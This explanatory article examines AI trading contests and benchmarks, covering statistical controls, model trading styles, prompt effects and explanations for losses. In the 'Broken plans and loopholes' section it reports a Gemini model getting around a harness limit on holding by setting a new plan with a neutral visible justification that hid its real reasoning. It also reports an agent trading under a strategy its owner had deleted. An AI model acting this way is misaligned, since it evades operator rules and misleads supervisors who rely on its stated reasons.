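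The contest would also need controls. A few hundred random traders, with the same coins, leverage, trading frequency and fees as the models, would show what luck could produce in that market. One of six models is more likely to do well by luck than a single model is, so the winner would have to beat about 99% of the random traders to meet the usual 5% standard. A buy-and-hold portfolio would show whether the models added anything to the market's own return. In *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), nine leading models wrote trading strategies for Chinese stocks, and none beat a portfolio that held the market in equal parts.

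Wang's study comes closest to this design. It covers 91 runs of six models in a rising market, a falling one and a crash followed by a rebound. Wang hid company names and dates in many runs to limit how much the models could rely on memory. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of the 2026 period were only 8.7 points apart. Wang also separated returns due to general market exposure from returns due to stock-picking, and found no significant gain from stock-picking in any run. The models' trades performed about as well as trades in random stocks from the same sector on the same day.

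This makes skill in Season 1 less likely but does not rule it out, because Wang's models traded stocks once a week without borrowing, and four of the six were small or inexpensive. Nof1 is planning a better test. ForkLog reported that Nof1 would try several prompts and model variants in parallel, and Sina reported that it also intends to run longer contests and compare the models with buy-and-hold and simple momentum strategies. Sina does not mention random traders, although Ross's program suggests that they would be easy to add.

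## Did the behaviour come from the models or the setup?

### The case for trading styles

Each model made thousands of decisions, so its habits may be easier to measure than its skill. Nof1 argued that the models had distinct trading styles, which stayed fairly consistent from run to run:

| Habit | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Shorting | Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Number of trades | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
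| Position size | Qwen3-Max | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Stated confidence | Qwen3-Max | GPT-5 |
| Distance from entry price to stop-loss and target | Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.1 | Qwen3-Max |

Confidence did not track results. Qwen's positions were often several times as large as those of GPT-5 and Gemini.

Nof1 published these findings before the season ended and based them largely on trial runs from before the launch. Its post doesn't include the number of runs, or figures for most of the habits. After the season ended, Protos repeated the findings on shorting alongside the final balances, which makes them look like results of the season.

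The season's records fit some of the reported patterns. Gemini made by far the most trades, and Qwen's positions were much larger than Gemini's. But all six models were long on 20 October, including the three that supposedly tended to short.

Season 1.5 offers better evidence because the market and the prompts had changed. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported Azhang as saying that Claude still preferred long positions, Gemini was willing to short and Qwen readily used high leverage, but Azhang gave no figures. Qwen also traded far more often than in Season 1, so a model's preference for long or short positions and its risk-taking may be more stable than its trading frequency.

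### How the prompt shaped the trading

All six models received the same prompts, so the prompts alone cannot explain why the models behaved differently. The prompts can account for behaviour the models shared, and can make small differences between models look large.

In early versions, Nof1 listed market data with the newest values first. Several models read the lists as oldest first, even though notes in the prompt explained the order. For example, the ten bitcoin prices in Claude's published prompt rise by $256 over 27 minutes. A model that read them backwards would see a fall of $256 and might take it as a reason to sell instead of buy. Nof1 fixed the error by listing the oldest values first. It had also used "free collateral" and "available cash" interchangeably, and some models couldn't decide what to do until Nof1 defined the terms.

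The largest change responded to costly overtrading in early runs. Nof1 rewrote the prompt to require exit plans, encourage fewer and larger positions, and tie position size to the model's stated confidence. It also introduced leverage.

Aiming for larger price moves reduces the share of each gain that goes to fees. Opening and closing a position costs about 0.09% of its value, which is 45% of a 0.2% gain but only about 3% of the 2.75% gain that Claude sought in its bitcoin trade. Leverage doesn't reduce that share, because it multiplies the gain and the fee equally. It also multiplies losses, so Nof1's own changes contributed to the size of the losses in Season 1.

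Differences in confidence and position size may reflect a single trait, because the prompt encouraged confident models to take larger positions. Qwen reported the highest confidence. It was also the only model running without reasoning, so some of its style may come from that setting.

Ross suspects that the styles reflect only "token bias". Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each has learned different probabilities for the next one. If one model tends to write a confidence of 0.85 where another writes 0.65, it will look bolder under Nof1's rules without having any deeper view of risk. One way to test this would be to rename the possible actions, or ask for confidence on a different scale, and see whether the styles persist. Nof1's post describes no such test. Someone trusting a model with money would have to manage its habits whatever their cause, but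 habits that come from token bias would be less likely to carry over to a new prompt.

### Consistency in other tests

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models with news, tools and memory over 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. The models managed simulated portfolios of US stocks and, separately, of Polymarket bets, using live prices. The researchers report distinct styles in both markets. For example, Llama 4 Scout kept more than 20% of its portfolio in cash, while GPT-5 nearly always kept less than 10%.

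Success did not carry over between the markets. GPT-4.1 had the best return in stocks, at 6.3%, but lost 34% on Polymarket. The paper's volatility figures also cast doubt on the claim about styles. If each model had a stable tendency to take risks, those with the most volatile stock portfolios should also have had the most volatile Polymarket portfolios, but the rank correlation between the two is almost exactly zero. DeepSeek-R1's portfolio was the least volatile of the 21 in stocks and the second most volatile on Polymarket. The test is imperfect because the models' volatility differed little in stocks, and other habits, such as holding cash, may be more consistent.

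The same model can evidently look cautious in one setup and bold in another, as GPT-5 and Grok 4 did in LiveTradeBench and Alpha Arena. Yu and colleagues describe GPT-5 as risk-seeking and Grok 4 as conservative in LiveTradeBench. In Alpha Arena, GPT-5 reported the lowest confidence and took much smaller positions than Qwen, while Grok spent most of the first week long in Dogecoin at 10x leverage.

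LiveTradeBench gives only one result per model in each market, so it cannot show whether a model would behave the same way again. *AlphaForgeBench* tested this by giving six models daily bitcoin data for 2025 and asking them each day to buy, hold or sell, without leverage, short positions or fees. Each model went through the same year five times, with the setting that controls randomness at zero.

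| Model | Agreement between runs | Approximate range of returns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | −20% to +5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | not reported |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84% | −40% to +10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | −30% to +10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 76% | −40% to −10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36–48% | −50% to about 0% |

Agreement means the share of days on which two runs chose the same action. (For Gemini 3 Pro, the paper also gives an average of 61%, which does not fit the range it reports for that model.) Some of the high agreement would occur by chance. GPT-5.2 held on about 80% of days, so two runs that placed their few trades at random would still agree about 66% of the time. A few different actions were enough to produce very different returns. Returns for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only one of these models that also traded in Season 1, differed by about 40 percentage points between runs on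 identical data.

The trading habits do not match Nof1's list well either. Grok 4.1 Fast traded more often than the other models, whereas Nof1 found that Grok 4 usually traded least. The newer version or the daily schedule could explain the difference.

The models were much more consistent when they wrote a trading strategy as code and a program carried it out. Gemini 3 Pro's strategies were aggressive, while those of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were cautious, and they stayed that way across assets and randomness settings. This is evidence against the narrowest version of Ross's suggestion, that the models' trading styles come only from a preference for words such as "buy". Models seem to have stable preferences about risk, but asking them for a new decision at every step adds a lot of noise.

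*When Agents Trade* (2025) found that swapping the language model within an agent design changed profits only modestly in live trading, and that changing the design around the same model had a far larger effect. In Wang's tests, one prompt rule to hold 30% cash in uncertain or risky markets cut the share of its money GPT-5.6 Luna held in stocks by 30 percentage points.

Barton and colleagues found similar effects among their trading agents on Hyperliquid. Each step up on a risk slider controlled by the agent's owner raised leverage by about 0.4x. The software also showed agents a short list of coins with large price moves or high trading volume. About 47% of new positions were in listed coins, compared with the 9% expected if agents had chosen at random. Agents made 1.75 times as many trades in coins just inside the list's cutoff as in those just outside it.

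Nearly all these agents ran the same Qwen model, so the study provides little evidence about how much the choice of model matters. A separate test that replayed recorded situations three times each found one large difference between models. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of coin or direction in 35% of cases, and two Qwen3.7 models did so in 90–95%.

The tests suggest that the setup largely determines how much risk a model takes and which information it responds to. The choice of model still affects preferences and how reliably a decision is repeated. The trading styles Nof1 described are best read as the behaviour of these models under its particular prompts.

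### Mistaken explanations

The rules of Season 1 exclude several popular explanations of the results. Grok could not have traded on social media sentiment, because the models received no news or posts. Anything it knew about Dogecoin's online following came from its training. The models also could not have learned from their losing trades during the season, because the harness did not show them their past decisions.

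Every new position required a stop-loss, so the losing models had them too. It is less clear how the harness enforced them. In Claude's published prompts, the bitcoin position has order numbers for its stop-loss and profit target, while the XRP position has −1 in both fields. This probably means that the XRP position had no standing exit orders and Claude had to close it itself when necessary. Even when enforced, a stop-loss limits the loss on one trade but does not prevent a long run of losing trades.

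Qwen and DeepSeek each made only about 2.5 trades a day, and a model that received data every two to three minutes could not trade at high frequency, yet 80eight credits them with excelling at it. GPT-5 and Gemini lost more than half their money on losing trades. 80eight blames their losses on caution that made them miss rallies, but missing a rally does not lose money.

### Broken plans and loopholes

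Some of the failures Nof1 describes matter more than the ranking for deciding whether to trust an agent with money. GPT-5 wrote "EMA20 reclaim" in an exit plan, presumably meaning that the price had climbed back above its 20-period moving average, and later expressed uncertainty about how to apply the phrase. A smaller Qwen model, which was not in the contest, bought at 4,463.70 and planned to take a profit at "+0.5% (4,477.47)". A 0.5% gain would have required a price of about 4,486, and 4,477.47 was only 0.3% above the entry price. In its reasoning, the model identified the discrepancy and hesitated, then kept the position instead of taking the profit.

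The harness contributed to this by leaving out the reasoning behind earlier plans. Nof1 thinks more context might fix such cases, but that it is harder to keep the notes a model writes to itself coherent over time.

A more worrying case comes from outside Season 1, in a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash on a separate version of the harness. The Season 1 contestant was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test harness showed the model its earlier actions, temporarily prohibited more than three holds in a row, and added an action for setting a trading plan and a one-line field for the model's thoughts. The model's internal reasoning contained a complaint that it could not hold a fourth time. It then got around the limit without breaking it by setting a new trading plan, writing a neutral justification in the visible field, and going back to holding.

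Holding may well have been the better trading decision. Nof1 reports only this example and does not say how often such behaviour occurred. The larger problem is that the stated reason differed from the internal one, so a supervisor who read only the visible field would have seen an ordinary change of plan.

Barton and colleagues found that an agent's words could also be a poor guide to its trades in 2026. Agents that calculated how far the price was from liquidation before opening a position took positions of the same size as agents that did not, and were liquidated more often (in 5.8% of cases compared with 1.2%). Another agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted. Automatic safeguards worked better. The researchers estimated that a fixed stop-loss and profit target on every position would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points.

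### Why the models lost

Azhang blames the losses mainly on missing scaffolding (the software and data around a model), an explanation that also suits Nof1's business. According to ThinkAdvisor, Azhang thinks language models are good at research and choosing tools but bad at judging how much each of the many influences on a price matters. Azhang also thinks they time and size their trades badly and trade too often. If this is right, newer models should still struggle with simple scaffolding but improve considerably with better scaffolding.

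Jim Moran argues that the contests gave the agents limited access to proprietary research and poor trade execution, and that the same agents should do better inside a high-end hedge fund. That does not mean they would make money there. Better execution could have recovered only part of the Season 1 losses, since the six models would still have lost about 20% with no fees at all. Moran's view therefore depends mostly on the value of the private research, which public contests cannot test.

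Alexander Izydorczyk, writing as magis, argues that quantitative funds never publish many of the practical techniques they use, so even a newer model with web search would lack crucial instructions unless the user supplied them. Public experiments also leave out most of what a fund does, from researching signals to analysing trading costs. Izydorczyk thinks agents may eventually reproduce the whole process, but expects anyone who succeeds to keep quiet. That makes the theory hard to test, because a lack of public successes could mean either that nobody has succeeded or that those who have are keeping it secret.

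Ross suspects that the task is too hard for any language model, though the post leaves open the possibility that better models or a better setup might help. If the suspicion is right, tools, memory and newer models would not bring lasting profits. Most professional fund managers also fail to beat the market, so failure at this task is not unique to language models.

### Newer models with tools and memory

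Season 1.5 gave some models news and memory, and most still lost money. The Hong Kong contest gave newer models tools, with mixed results. Barton and colleagues provide a larger test, because their agents had ten tools as well as memory. Between 8 June and 26 July 2026, the agents lost about $217,000, mostly in imaginary money. Without fees, they would still have lost $148,000. The simulation was also generous, because it ignored funding payments and the price slippage in real orders.

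Giving these agents more information did not measurably improve their performance, whether it came as recommendations from a separate research agent or as a prompt with 770,000 tokens of context. Agents that wrote to their memory more often tended to do worse, although losing money may have led them to write more notes.

The results partly support Azhang's view. Automatic exits reduced the losses, so better scaffolding helps. But none of the 16 exit rules that the researchers tried made the agents profitable. Azhang could reply that the scaffolding was still not good enough, but this would be more convincing if Nof1 specified in advance what scaffolding would be good enough.

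Wang's historical tests count against the view that secrecy explains the failures. A textbook trend-following rule that anyone can look up gained 19.0% in 2026, while no model averaged more than 8.1%. The comparison somewhat favours the rule, since it was the best of five and the other four made less than 5% that year. Wang also found that removing the news, or replacing it with another company's, made no clear difference to the two models tested. They did follow explicit rules reliably, which fits Izydorczyk's point that the user has to supply the method.

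AI models have had better results on narrower tasks. ThinkAdvisor describes a benchmark by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha in which ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. The models had company filings, analysts' forecasts and web search. The report does not include how well a simple guess would have done, and a correct earnings forecast does not guarantee a profitable trade.

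Optiver's *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)* describes similar progress in the trading firm's own tests. Newer models did better on both an exam for interns and a simulation for traders with six months' experience, but Optiver's traders still outperformed them in the simulation. The models understood the theory but often failed to update their estimates after making a trade. They also tended to bet too little when the odds were in their favour, whereas the bets in Season 1, where Nof1 had encouraged large positions, were too big.

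This progress gives some reason to doubt that the task is beyond all such models, but Optiver's tests do not measure profits in a live market. The live evidence from Barton and colleagues comes mostly from Qwen3.7-Plus, which cost about a twenty-fifth as much to run as Claude Fable 5 in their replay. We can therefore infer little from this evidence about how the strongest models of late 2026 would trade with good tools.
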